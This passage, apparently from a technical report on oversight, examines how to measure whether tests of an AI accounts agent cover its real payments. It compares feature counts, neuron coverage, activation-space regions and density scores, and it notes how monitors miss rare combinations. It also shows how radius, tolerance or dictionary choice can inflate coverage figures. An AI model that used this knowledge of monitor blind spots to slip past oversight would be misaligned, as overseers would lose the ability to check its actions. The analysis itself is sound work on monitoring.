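| Instruction by email | 900 | 35 |
| Foreign currency | 700 | 12 |
| Urgent wording | 150 | 0 |
| Credit note | 100 | 0 |
| Placeholder name | 0 | 60 |

Six features occur in real use and five in the tests, so the formula gives 5/6, or 83%. This overstates coverage because one of the five, placeholder names, occurs only in the tests. With enough such features, FAC could exceed 100%. Counting only the features that occur in both sets gives 4/6, or 67%. The tests lack urgent wording and credit notes, and an engineer who reads those labels knows which tests to write.

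FAC weights every feature equally, whereas oversight coverage is a share of actions. If 50 real actions had both urgent wording and a credit note, then 200 actions had at least one feature missing from the tests, and the other 4,800 had only features that the tests included. Suppose the inspected region contains every state whose active features all occur in inspected states. Oversight coverage is then 96%, even though the tests covered only 67% of the features.

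A feature counts as covered if even one example of it has been inspected, which is weak evidence of coverage. If the company required 20 examples, the foreign currency feature would no longer count. At least 700 real actions would then fall outside the covered region, so coverage would be at most 86%.

Selecting relevant features also brings back some of the trouble with calibration. If the language model discards the credit-note feature as irrelevant to payments, the feature disappears from both sets and can't be counted as missing. Keeping every feature avoids this, but the list of gaps may be full of features for punctuation and document formats.

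### How the count grows with more tests

The share of a dictionary's features that a set of texts activates depends on the number of texts, the layer the states come from and the size of the dictionary. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026) drew sets of prompts of increasing size and counted the features that each set activated at least once. At layer 0, the earliest, several dictionaries passed 99% coverage. Deeper layers had lower coverage for similar numbers of prompts, which fits with some features being very rare or never activating.

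The paper gives the number of prompts needed to reach 99% as "2¹⁴ ≈ 8K", but 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and 2¹³ is 8,192. The difference matters most for rare features. A feature active in 1% of prompts has an 87% chance of being active at least once in 200 random prompts. A feature active in 0.01% of prompts has a 2% chance with 200 prompts, 56% with 8,192 and 81% with 16,384. Coverage therefore rises quickly while the tests reach common features and then slows, so many rare features can remain unseen even when the curve looks almost flat.

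The size of the dictionary can change the percentage even when the model and the prompts stay the same. With a reference set of 200 Wikipedia passages on GPT-2, Joshi and colleagues report coverage of 71.9% for a dictionary of 32,000 features and 39.1% for one of 128,000, although the larger dictionary had more active features (about 50,000 compared with 23,000). A company could therefore improve its reported percentage by switching to a smaller dictionary, without running any new tests. Using the features active in real use as the denominator, as in FAC, excludes features that never activate, but it doesn't make figures from different dictionaries comparable.

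### Every feature covered, few pairs covered

A set of tests can include every feature and still miss most ways in which features occur together. Suppose that a dictionary has 32,000 features and that each state activates 100 of them. In principle, 320 tests could cover every feature, because 320 × 100 = 32,000. The number of pairs of features is

32,000 × 31,999 / 2 ≈ 512 million

Each state contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so the 320 tests would cover at most about 1.6 million pairs, or 0.3% of the total. Even if no pair repeated, all 20,000 of the company's test episodes would cover only 19%.

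Rare combinations explain much of the difference. If two features each occur in 1% of states, independently of each other, they occur together in 0.01%. A random sample of 600 inspected states has a 99.8% chance of including each feature at least once, but only a 6% chance of including a state with both.

Most of the 512 million pairs may never occur in real use, so the company could count only those that appear in its logged states. In the seven-feature example, suppose 300 real payments combined a foreign currency with an instruction by email, but no inspected test did. If none of these payments had urgent wording or a credit note, requiring coverage of every pair of features would reduce oversight coverage from 96% to 90%.

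This rule is too strict for a realistic dictionary. A state with 100 active features is inside the region only if all 4,950 pairs of those features have occurred in inspected states. If each pair independently had a 99.9% chance of having occurred, fewer than 1% of such states would qualify. But if only ten of the features influenced the payment, only 45 pairs would need checking, and about 96% of states would qualify.

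*RACC* keeps pairs manageable by using only 64 directions, which make 2,016 pairs. In one of the study's examples, a harmless prompt asking the model to explain how it protects user data from hackers covered 276 of them, so a high score for combinations doesn't by itself identify a dangerous test. The measure also can't distinguish an invoice from a credit note unless they differ along one of the 64 directions.

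### What a dictionary can get wrong

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, so two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different dictionaries, even if both rebuild the model's states equally well. One dictionary might have one feature for all invoices, while the other has separate features for domestic and foreign invoices. Tests with only domestic invoices would then cover 100% of the invoice features in the first dictionary and 50% in the second.

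*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions splitting and absorption as known faults of learned dictionaries. In absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general feature in some cases that the general feature should include. For example, a feature for payments might stay inactive on salary payments because a salary feature is active instead. An evaluator who counted payments by the general feature would miss the salaries.

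A feature can also respond to unrelated things, the problem features were supposed to solve. Joshi and colleagues describe a GPT-2 feature that was active on text about fish-spawning areas, transmission lines, alimony payments and alarm clocks. A test about alarm clocks would cover this feature but provide no evidence about alimony payments.

Dictionaries may omit features altogether. Whatever the decoder fails to reconstruct stays in an unlabeled error term, x − x̂. If an agent's state before a payment is unusual only in this term, every active feature could be familiar and the payment would count as covered. The company can partly guard against this by measuring how large the error term is in each inspected state and not counting real states with larger errors as covered, but an error of ordinary size can still have unfamiliar content.

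A complete dictionary of a model's features seems unlikely soon. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term focus on fully explaining models by breaking them into interpretable components. Its priorities now include monitoring and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, which don't require a full list of features.

Some evidence suggests that learned features reflect more than the accidents of one training run. Li and colleagues found a feature space shared across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, so missing features found in one model could guide the training of another. This result supports using features to find gaps, but agreement on which features are useful does not establish agreement on a full count of them. If the company reports a coverage percentage, it should train several dictionaries with different seeds and give the whole range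 of results. A payment that counts as uncovered in every dictionary deserves more attention than one that counts as uncovered in only one.

### A second look at neurons

Learned dictionaries became popular because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that this view was mistaken. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and once shared the earlier view, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job.

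According to the essay, much of the earlier confusion came from weak tools and from flaws in the networks that researchers studied. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. In an improved architecture with the same training data and model size, at least 99% were.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a larger Qwen model. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. The paper also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its values. Coverage criteria could use these percentiles in place of the arbitrary thresholds that earlier studies had to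 tune for each model.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output, as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because a neuron can have many triggers and still make the same contribution each time.

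If neurons are good units, the company wouldn't need a dictionary. Everyone who examined the same model would count the same neurons, with no random seed or error term. But the company would have to record the right values. Arora and colleagues compared the intermediate values inside the MLP with its final outputs on a simple task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce the model's behaviour while every other unit stayed at its average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller with the intermediate values, and with a better search method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. Neurons and sparse autoencoder features did about equally well.

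The same method could make pairs easier to handle by identifying the few neurons that drive a payment, so the company could ignore the rest. But deciding whether to pay an invoice is far more complicated than choosing between "is" and "are", and may involve many more neurons.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active on each token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At 21.5% per token, counting single neurons would soon stop being informative. If each neuron had an independent 21.5% chance of being needed on any token, 20 tokens would cover 99% of them.

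Ren and colleagues found that errors and harmless typos raise neuron coverage by nearly the same amount, and cleaner neurons don't change that finding either. Neurons may be more useful for recognising particular kinds of text. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

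A neuron can make the same clear contribution in very different situations. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. A tester who asked only about the Bible would have covered this neuron without learning anything about how the model handles requests to crack passwords.

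## Regions drawn around inspected states

An evaluator can count neurons or learned features. Alternatively, the evaluator can treat each inspected state as a point in activation space, draw a region around the points, and count a payment as covered if its state falls inside. A real payment's state will almost never match an inspected one exactly, so the coverage figure depends on how far the region extends beyond the points.

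### Four ways to draw the region

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, one that responds to new payees and another to emailed invoices. The company has inspected three states: a routine payment at (1, 1), a payment to a new payee at (4, 1) and an emailed invoice from a known supplier at (1, 4).

The simplest region uses on/off patterns. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each neuron is on or off. A new state is inside the region if its pattern differs from some inspected pattern in at most γ neurons. If the threshold for "on" is 2, the inspected patterns are off–off, on–off and off–on.

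Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, use the box formed by each neuron's range instead. A state s is inside if, for every neuron j,

minᵢ sᵢⱼ ≤ sⱼ ≤ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the value of neuron j in inspected state i. In the example, both neurons have to be between 1 and 4.

The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the inspected states, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For the three states here, it is the triangle with those states at its corners. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) tests whether a new state is in the hull by looking for a flat boundary with that state on one side and all the inspected states on the other, which exists only if the new state is outside.

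The last method draws a ball of radius r around every inspected state. A new state is inside if its nearest inspected neighbour is close enough:

minᵢ ‖s − sᵢ‖ ≤ r

A stricter version requires the k-th nearest neighbour to be within r, so that one odd test can't cover a payment by itself.

The table applies the four methods to three new states, allowing no flipped neurons and using a radius of 0.5.

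| New state | Pattern | Box | Hull | Balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 3) | inside | inside | inside | outside |
| (3.5, 3.5) | outside | inside | outside | outside |
| (4.3, 1) | inside | outside | outside | inside |

The state at (3.5, 3.5) is an emailed invoice from a new payee, a combination nobody inspected, and only the box includes it. The state at (4.3, 1) is very close to an inspected payment, but the box and the hull exclude it. Coverage is two in three with patterns or the box, and one in three with the hull or the balls. Allowing one flipped neuron in the patterns, or raising the balls' radius to 3, would raise coverage to 100%.

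### Results from image classifiers

Researchers developed pattern and box regions for monitors that warn when an image classifier's activations are unlike those it had on its training images. The networks were tiny by current standards, so the figures from this work are mostly of historical interest.

Cheng and colleagues built a region for each class from the training images that the network had classified correctly. On handwritten digits, with a monitor on a layer of 40 neurons, 7.66% of test images fell outside the regions when no flips were allowed, and the network had misclassified 10.70% of those. With two flips allowed, 0.6% fell outside, and the network had misclassified 31.66% of them. Allowing two flips therefore made a warning more likely to indicate an error, but fewer of the errors triggered one. The network's overall error rate was 1.19%, so the strict regions excluded about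 69% of all its errors and the looser ones 16%.

For stop signs, raising the tolerance from zero flips to three reduced the share of images outside the region from 32.92% to 4.58%. If the share inside is read as coverage, coverage rose from 67% to 95% with no new tests. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 images, in which errors outside the region would have fallen from 8 to 6.

Three flips would be a very small tolerance in a large model. For the stop signs, Cheng and colleagues monitored 21 neurons, a quarter of an 84-neuron layer, so three flips were about 14% of the monitored neurons. The same share of the accounts agent's 8,000 neurons would be more than 1,100 flips.

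Henzinger and colleagues checked 10,000 digits in about 2 seconds with boxes and 17 seconds with on/off patterns, and the pattern method ran out of memory on the 84-neuron layer. (The company could avoid the memory problem by storing its 600 patterns as a list and counting flips against each.) They also sorted the states of each class into clusters and drew a box around each cluster, which leaves the empty space between clusters outside the region. They present most of their detection results in charts. In one test with five familiar digits and five that the network had never seen, making the boxes 9% larger removed all the false alarms.

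*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) measures how much less space the boxes around clusters cover than the single large box. It divides the large box into equal cells and counts the share that the smaller boxes touch. In its worked example, the boxes around two clusters, containing five points in total, touch 7 of 25 cells, or 28%. The paper also draws boxes around the states of images that the network got wrong, and the monitor outputs "uncertain" when a new state falls in both kinds of box. The company could do the same with episodes in which a reader found a fault.

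In experiments on digits, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs, the monitors raised few false alarms but missed a great many of the clothing pictures. With more and smaller clusters, they caught more. In the extreme case, every cluster contains one state, every box shrinks to a point, and coverage drops to almost zero. The number of clusters is therefore also a tolerance setting.

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020), a monitor on a laboratory race track raised false alarms because of trivial changes, such as in the lighting. For each training image, Cheng computed the lowest and highest value every neuron could take if the input changed by up to a chosen amount Δ, and built the box from those bounds. An input within Δ of a training image then can't trigger a warning. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. Cheng reports that the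 detection rate stayed roughly the same but gives no figure. The paper also extends on/off patterns to two bits per neuron, which distinguishes four ranges of values instead of two.

With text, the company would have to apply Δ to the activations at an early layer, which Cheng's method allows. But worst-case bounds usually get looser with more layers, and after 40 they might include almost any value.

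### What happens in thousands of dimensions

Each neuron has a 2/(n + 1) chance of being outside the range of n inspected states, so if the layer has d independent neurons, the chance that all of them are in range is

Pr(inside the box) = ((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵈ

One way to draw a region around inspected states is to record the lowest and highest value each neuron took. For a layer of 4,096 neurons that vary independently, a new state has a 44% chance of falling inside the region drawn from 10,000 inspected states, and about a one in a million chance with 600, even if the tests represent real use perfectly.

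Convex hulls are worse. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls in the hull of the existing data. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball, which says that as d grows, new points keep landing in the hull only if the number of existing points exceeds

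2^(d/2) / d

At 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points.

Internal states behave in much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512-number states of an image classifier trained on ImageNet and kept 10, 20 or 30 of the numbers at random. The hull of a million training images contained 90% of the test images in 10 dimensions, 26% in 20 and 1% in 30. Yousefzadeh studied a classifier trained on the small images of CIFAR-10 and found every test image outside the hull in both a 4,096-dimensional layer and a 64-dimensional one.

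These networks classify new images well even though nearly all of those images are outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside it doesn't indicate poor performance. Distance from the hull may be more useful. Yousefzadeh found that, in pixel space, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was only about a quarter as far from the hull as the two most distant training images were from each other. The company could count payments within some distance of the hull as covered, but it would again have to choose a radius.

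Balls are a problem because the distances between states become almost equal. Suppose the 8,000 numbers in a state are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. Two random states are then about 126 apart, and nearly every pair is within 4 of that distance. With 600 inspected states, a radius of 122 would cover less than 1% of new payments, and a radius of 126 would cover more than 99%. The company could therefore get almost any coverage figure it wanted by changing the radius by 3%.

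### Fewer dimensions than neurons

Because the activations of real neurons rise and fall together, the states may occupy a thin, curved sheet within the full space. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set. A sheet of paper has intrinsic dimension 2, even when crumpled.

Most estimates use distances to neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows roughly as rᵈ. If a point's 32nd neighbour is μ times as far away as its 16th, then

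d ≈ ln 2 / ln μ

A ratio of 1.035 gives a dimension of about 20.

Recent estimates for language models are very low. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied 28 open models with 768 to 4,096 numbers per state. They took the state at the last token of the prompt, mostly in multiple-choice questions, and the estimates generally fell between 5 and 37. In six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, puts the intrinsic dimension at 1% to 3% of the number of coordinates. Treating these dimensions as independent coordinates changes the chance of being in the box dramatically:

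| Independent coordinates | 600 inspected states | 10,000 inspected states |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 37 | 88% | 99.3% |
| 4,096 | 0.0001% | 44% |

600 transcripts are plenty if this substitution is right, but it is probably too generous, because the box limits each of the 4,096 neurons rather than the 37 underlying coordinates. Each neuron may respond to a different mixture of the 37, and a state has to stay in range on every mixture. The more directions a region restricts, the closer it comes to the convex hull, which restricts every possible direction. The true figure for 37 dimensions could therefore be well below 88%.

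Correlation also doesn't change the average number of neurons out of range, which is 2d/(n + 1). For 4,096 neurons and 600 inspected states, that is 13.6 per payment. If 88% of payments had none, the other 12% would have to average about 117 each. The company could check this on its stored states by building the box from 500 of them and counting out-of-range neurons in the other 100.

A low intrinsic dimension does not make new points more likely to fall inside the hull. One number locates a point on a circle, yet every new point on the circle lies outside the hull of the earlier ones. Balestriero and colleagues simulated data on a winding one-dimensional path and found that the number of points needed for the hull to contain a new one still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the path.

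The number of flat directions in use is a different quantity, and *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) notes that it should be at least as large as the intrinsic dimension. One common measure is the participation ratio, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) applies to the residual stream. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, then

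PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The measure equals d when variance is equal in all d directions, and 1 when only one direction has any variance. Two directions with variances of 3 and 1 give 16/10, or 1.6. The number of samples also limits the measure, as *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out, so an estimate from 600 states cannot exceed 599.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) gives a reason to include low-variance directions in the region as well as high-variance ones. In 18 models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, the directions most closely tied to the next token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts that called for a one-token answer. But the large, low-variance remainder was necessary for generating text. Disturbing the highest-variance directions near the prediction changed the output at once, and disturbing the next group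 changed it only several tokens later. In a payment call, the payee and the amount come several tokens after the function name, so a region drawn only in the top few directions might cover the decision to pay but miss the choice of payee.

The estimates are also in dispute. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the usual methods give values far too low when the true dimension is high. They also prove that intrinsic dimension can't increase from one layer to the next under a smoothness condition that they argue most networks meet. Published estimates nearly always rise in the early layers, so they can't be tracking the true value. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates instead reflect how evenly the variance is spread over directions. The figures of 5 and 37 are still evidence that states are far from independent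 noise, but they aren't reliable enough to use as exact values in the box formula.

The estimated intrinsic dimension also depends on the data. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found a higher intrinsic dimension for nouns than for prepositions in ordinary text, but the order reversed when they matched the number of different words and the examples per word. The estimate also depends on whether the neighbourhood is small enough to contain only examples of the same word. Most of these estimates come from models reading Wikipedia, and the figure could be very different for an accounts agent whose episodes nearly all end in the same few tokens.

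### Layer, scale and tolerance

In the same study, Osman and colleagues took 10,000 states from the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B, each at the last word of a passage. In the early and middle layers, a state's nearest neighbours were almost all states for the same word, even though the passages before it differed. By the final layer, that share had fallen to between 20% and 40% in the most varied sets. If some of the company's payments have a line break just before the tool call and others have a colon, a ball at layer 10 might mainly sort payments by punctuation. The company can reduce this problem by choosing a position where the token is always the same, or by comparing only states with the same last token.

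A fixed cutoff doesn't work across models either. Some evaluators prefer cosine similarity to distance because it compares the directions of two states and ignores their lengths. Schulte and Rügamer found that the average similarity between states from unrelated prompts was around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models but around 0.8 in a Pythia model. A cutoff of 0.5 would therefore classify typical states from unrelated prompts as close in the Pythia model but far apart in the Llama models.

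Raw distance can also mislead because some neurons vary much more than others. Suppose one neuron usually varies by about 100 and another by about 1. A routine payment differs from its nearest inspected state by 30 on the first and 0.3 on the second, and a strange payment differs by 10 and 5. In raw distance, the routine payment is farther away, at 30.0 against 11.2. After dividing each difference by the neuron's usual variation, the strange payment is farther away, at 5.0 against 0.4. Henzinger and colleagues rejected balls because a ball has the same radius in every direction. They had drawn large balls around whole groups of states, but small balls around single states have the same fault.

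Rescaling neurons doesn't change which states fall inside a box, but rotating the residual stream does. The reverse is true for balls. Neither operation changes which states fall inside the convex hull, but the hull contains almost none of the state space.

With balls, a few inspected states can also account for most of the coverage. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) describes hubness, the tendency of a few points near the centre of the data to become near neighbours of many others as the dimension grows. If 3,000 of the company's 5,000 payments were close to the same inspected episode, the coverage of all 3,000 would depend on how well one person had read one transcript. A report should therefore give the number of payments that each inspected state covers, at least for the states that cover the most.

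Widening the tolerance radius never lowers the coverage figure, and a wide enough radius makes it 100%, whatever the layer and scale. To limit its own freedom to adjust the figure, the company could set the radius before looking at any real payments. For example, it could hold back 100 of the 600 inspected states and choose the smallest radius that puts 95 of them within that distance of at least one of the other 500. If real payments came from the same distribution as the tests, about 95% of them would be covered, so a figure of 70% would be a sign that real use differs from testing.

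Under this rule, adding unusual test episodes may increase the radius needed to reach 95%, because it spreads the inspected states out. The larger balls may then include payments unlike any that anyone has examined. The rule also doesn't establish that evidence about one state applies to others within a distance of r. To establish that, the company needs to know how often two inspected states within r of each other received different verdicts.

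Cheng and colleagues set their tolerance similarly, widening the region on labelled images until the network was often wrong about images outside it. They had over a hundred misread digits to set it by. An agent that passes nearly all its tests has very few failures, and if none of them is near a correct payment, the company can't tell how far from a correct payment a good verdict remains reliable.

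## Density estimates of how familiar a state is

A ball of fixed radius gives the same answer whether one inspected state lies near a payment or fifty do. A density estimate keeps that difference. It is a fitted function that gives any point a score for how common states near it are in a reference set. The company could fit one, f, to its inspected states and choose a threshold λ, so that the inspected region becomes

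R = all states s with f(s) ≥ λ

The value of λ could be chosen using held-back inspected states, as the radius of the balls could be. Most methods for computing familiarity scores come from research on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those in a given reference dataset.

### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measure how surprising an input is compared with a network's training data. One of their two measures uses kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell-shaped bump K on each reference state and averages the bumps:

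f(s) = (1/n) Σ K(s − sᵢ)

surprise(s) = −log f(s)

Suppose one neuron had the values 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 5 in four inspected states. New values of 0.9 and 5.5 are both 0.5 away from the nearest inspected value, so balls of equal radius around the inspected values would cover both or neither. With bumps of standard deviation 0.5, the density is 0.24 at 0.9 and 0.12 at 5.5, which gives a surprise of 1.4 and 2.1 respectively. The value 0.9 is more familiar because it is near three inspected values, while 5.5 is near only one.

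This advantage disappears in thousands of dimensions. Kim, Feldt and Yoo set the width of the bumps with Scott's rule, a standard formula. For 600 states and 8,000 independent neurons, it gives a width of about one standard deviation, but even the nearest inspected states are more than 120 standard deviations away. An inspected state at a distance of 124 then adds about 10⁵⁴ times as much to the sum as one at 125, so the density depends almost entirely on the nearest state. The company would first have to reduce its states to far fewer dimensions.

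The other measure is for networks that sort inputs into classes, and it divides one distance by another:

surprise(s) = a / b

Here a is the distance from the new state to the nearest reference state of the same class, and b is the distance from that reference state to the nearest one of a different class. The company could use "pay" and "hold" as classes. Suppose a new "pay" state is 2 away from the nearest inspected "pay" state. If that inspected state is 10 away from the nearest inspected "hold" state, the new state's surprise is 2/10 = 0.2. If the distance between the two inspected states is only 2.5, the surprise is 2/2.5 = 0.8, because the new state lies close to where the agent's decision changes.

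Surprise coverage then applies to a whole set of tests. It divides the range from 0 to an upper limit U into equal buckets:

surprise coverage = (buckets that some test falls in) / (all buckets)

With an upper bound of U = 2 and four buckets, tests with surprise scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 fill two buckets, so coverage is 50%. A credit note and a foreign salary payment could both score 1.2 and fill the same bucket, so coverage reflects the variety of surprise scores more than the variety of situations. Surprise has no upper limit, and Kim, Feldt and Yoo chose U by hand for each network. They note that an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign given to an animal classifier.

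Image classifiers made more mistakes on test images that these scores rated as more surprising. But the results depended heavily on the layer. For one kind of adversarial image, the density measure had an AUROC of at least 99% in three layers of a digit classifier but 38% in the last hidden layer. Chance is 50%, so in that layer the measure tended to rate the adversarial images as less surprising than ordinary ones. The distance ratio still reached 99% there.

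### A single bell-shaped cloud

Mahalanobis distance replaces the many small bumps with one large one. If μ is the average of the reference states and Σ is their covariance matrix, then

d²(s) = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

If states follow a Gaussian distribution (the standard bell curve), log f(s) equals a constant minus d²/2, so a threshold on the distance d is equivalent to a threshold on the density f(s).

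Suppose one neuron responds to the size of an invoice and another to the size of the order it refers to. Let x and y be their values, in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of 0.8. The formula becomes

d² = (x² + y² − 1.6xy) / 0.36

A large invoice for a large order, at (2, 2), has a squared Mahalanobis distance (d²) of 4.4 from the average, while a large invoice for a small order, at (2, −2), has a d² of 40. Both are 2.8 from the average in ordinary distance, and a box from −2 to 2 on each axis would include both. In a two-dimensional Gaussian, 95% of states have a d² below 6.0, so a threshold there would include the first invoice and exclude the suspicious second one.

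Rotating the space or rescaling its neurons doesn't change d², provided the company recalculates μ and Σ, so d² avoids the boxes' sensitivity to rotation and the balls' sensitivity to scale. But the formula uses the inverse of Σ, which doesn't exist when 600 states vary in at most 599 of 8,000 directions. A common fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ. Even a small difference from μ in the other 7,401 directions then adds a lot to d². The 600 states don't differ from μ in those directions, but the state for nearly every new payment does, so the company has to set its threshold using inspected states that it left out of the fit.

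Averaging a text's states over its tokens can hide differences here too, as *AP-OOD* (2026) points out. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which detects failures in models that control robots, instead computes a distance for each token position and keeps the largest. The company could do this for the tokens that name the payee and the amount.

A Gaussian is a reasonable first approximation for the internal states of language models. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, found that these states in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models mostly have a single peak and a roughly Gaussian shape, with a few extreme outliers. An accounts agent's states while making payments might still form several clusters, which a single Gaussian would describe badly.

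The outliers can be very large. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on the same 5,000 texts. The largest activation ranged from little more than 100 in some models to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. In 20 of the 24 models, at least one activation was both above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for its token.

One such coordinate can dominate an ordinary distance. In Qwen3-8B, the peak was 17,664 and the median for the same token was 3.14. If the peak differs by 1% between two payments, it adds as much to the squared distance as about 3,200 other coordinates that each differ by 3.14. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation helps when every state has the peak. If only one of the 600 inspected states has it, the standard deviation is about 720, and an ordinary difference of 3 in that coordinate shrinks to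 0.004, so the coordinate hardly counts. The company should check whether its chosen token has such peaks, since some models may have none large enough to matter. Chen and colleagues found that models which route tokens to sub-networks had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than those of ordinary models of similar size.

### Neuron activation coverage

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, start from the coverage criteria of software testing and end with a score for single inputs. They first weight each neuron's activation z by its influence on the output. The weight g is the gradient of a measure of how far the network's output probabilities are from a uniform guess. A function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

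ẑ = σ(z × g)

They then make a histogram of ẑ for each neuron over a set of training images. If κ(ẑ) is the height of the histogram, the neuron's coverage score is

Φ(ẑ) = min(κ(ẑ), r) / r

The cap r is the density at which a value counts as fully covered. With r = 2, three neurons with densities of 6, 1 and 0 score 1, 0.5 and 0. The input's score for a layer is the average over that layer's neurons, here 0.5, and the scores for several layers are added together.

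This method is closely related to k-multisection coverage, a measure from coverage testing that also divides each neuron's range into sections but records only whether the tests reached each one. If r is so low that a single training image is enough to cover a section fully, averaging Φ over all sections and neurons gives the share of sections reached, which is k-multisection coverage apart from the weighting and the fixed range from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues use this kind of average to judge a whole network. To judge one new input, they look up Φ only for the sections that its neuron activations fall in. Both uses rest on the idea from software testing that faults are more likely in states the data rarely reached.

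The published results compare how well the method and 21 others tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The table gives average AUROCs for three of the methods. Relative Mahalanobis distance is the distance to a class's own Gaussian minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

| Network and familiar images | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Neuron activation coverage |
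|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 69.4% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.2% | 86.4% | 95.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 92.6% | 92.6% | 93.2% |

ViT-B/16 is the only transformer in the table, and the method has almost no lead on it. The results also depend on the settings. On CIFAR-100, using one layer instead of four reduced the AUROC from 87.0% to 58.4%. On CIFAR-10, one poor choice for the steepness of σ reduced it from 93.2% to 54.7%.

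Weighting by influence is the most promising part for oversight, because it gives less weight to differences that have little effect on the rest of the network. A language model also outputs probabilities, so the company could compute the same gradients just before a tool call. But Liu and colleagues tested only image models.

Recognising unfamiliar inputs is also different from recognising mistakes. *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) adapted neural activation coverage to small networks that predict numbers, and compared it with two established methods. It was the best of the three at detecting artificially shifted data on six of ten datasets. On familiar data, its scores had the weakest correlation with the size of the network's errors on seven of the ten.

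Like neuron coverage, this score misses unusual combinations. In the invoice example, each neuron's histogram is bell-shaped and equally high at −2 and 2. The large invoice for a small order therefore gets the same coverage score as the large invoice for a large order, although their squared Mahalanobis distances are 40 and 4.4. Because the score averages over neurons, it also changes little when a single neuron takes a new value. If one of 8,000 neurons takes a value that never occurred in any inspected state, the score falls by at most 0.0125 percentage points.

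### A generative model of activations

A more flexible approach is to train a neural network to learn the whole distribution, including clusters and combinations. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and called it the Generative Latent Prior. They trained it on one billion residual stream states from a middle layer of a Llama model as it read web pages. They made versions for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the longest training run took 5.6 days on one graphics processor.

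Training mixes a real state s with random noise ε, where t is the share of noise:

z = (1 − t)s + tε

The network receives z and t and predicts ε − s, the direction from the state to the noise. To generate a new state, it starts from pure noise and takes many small steps opposite to the predicted direction.

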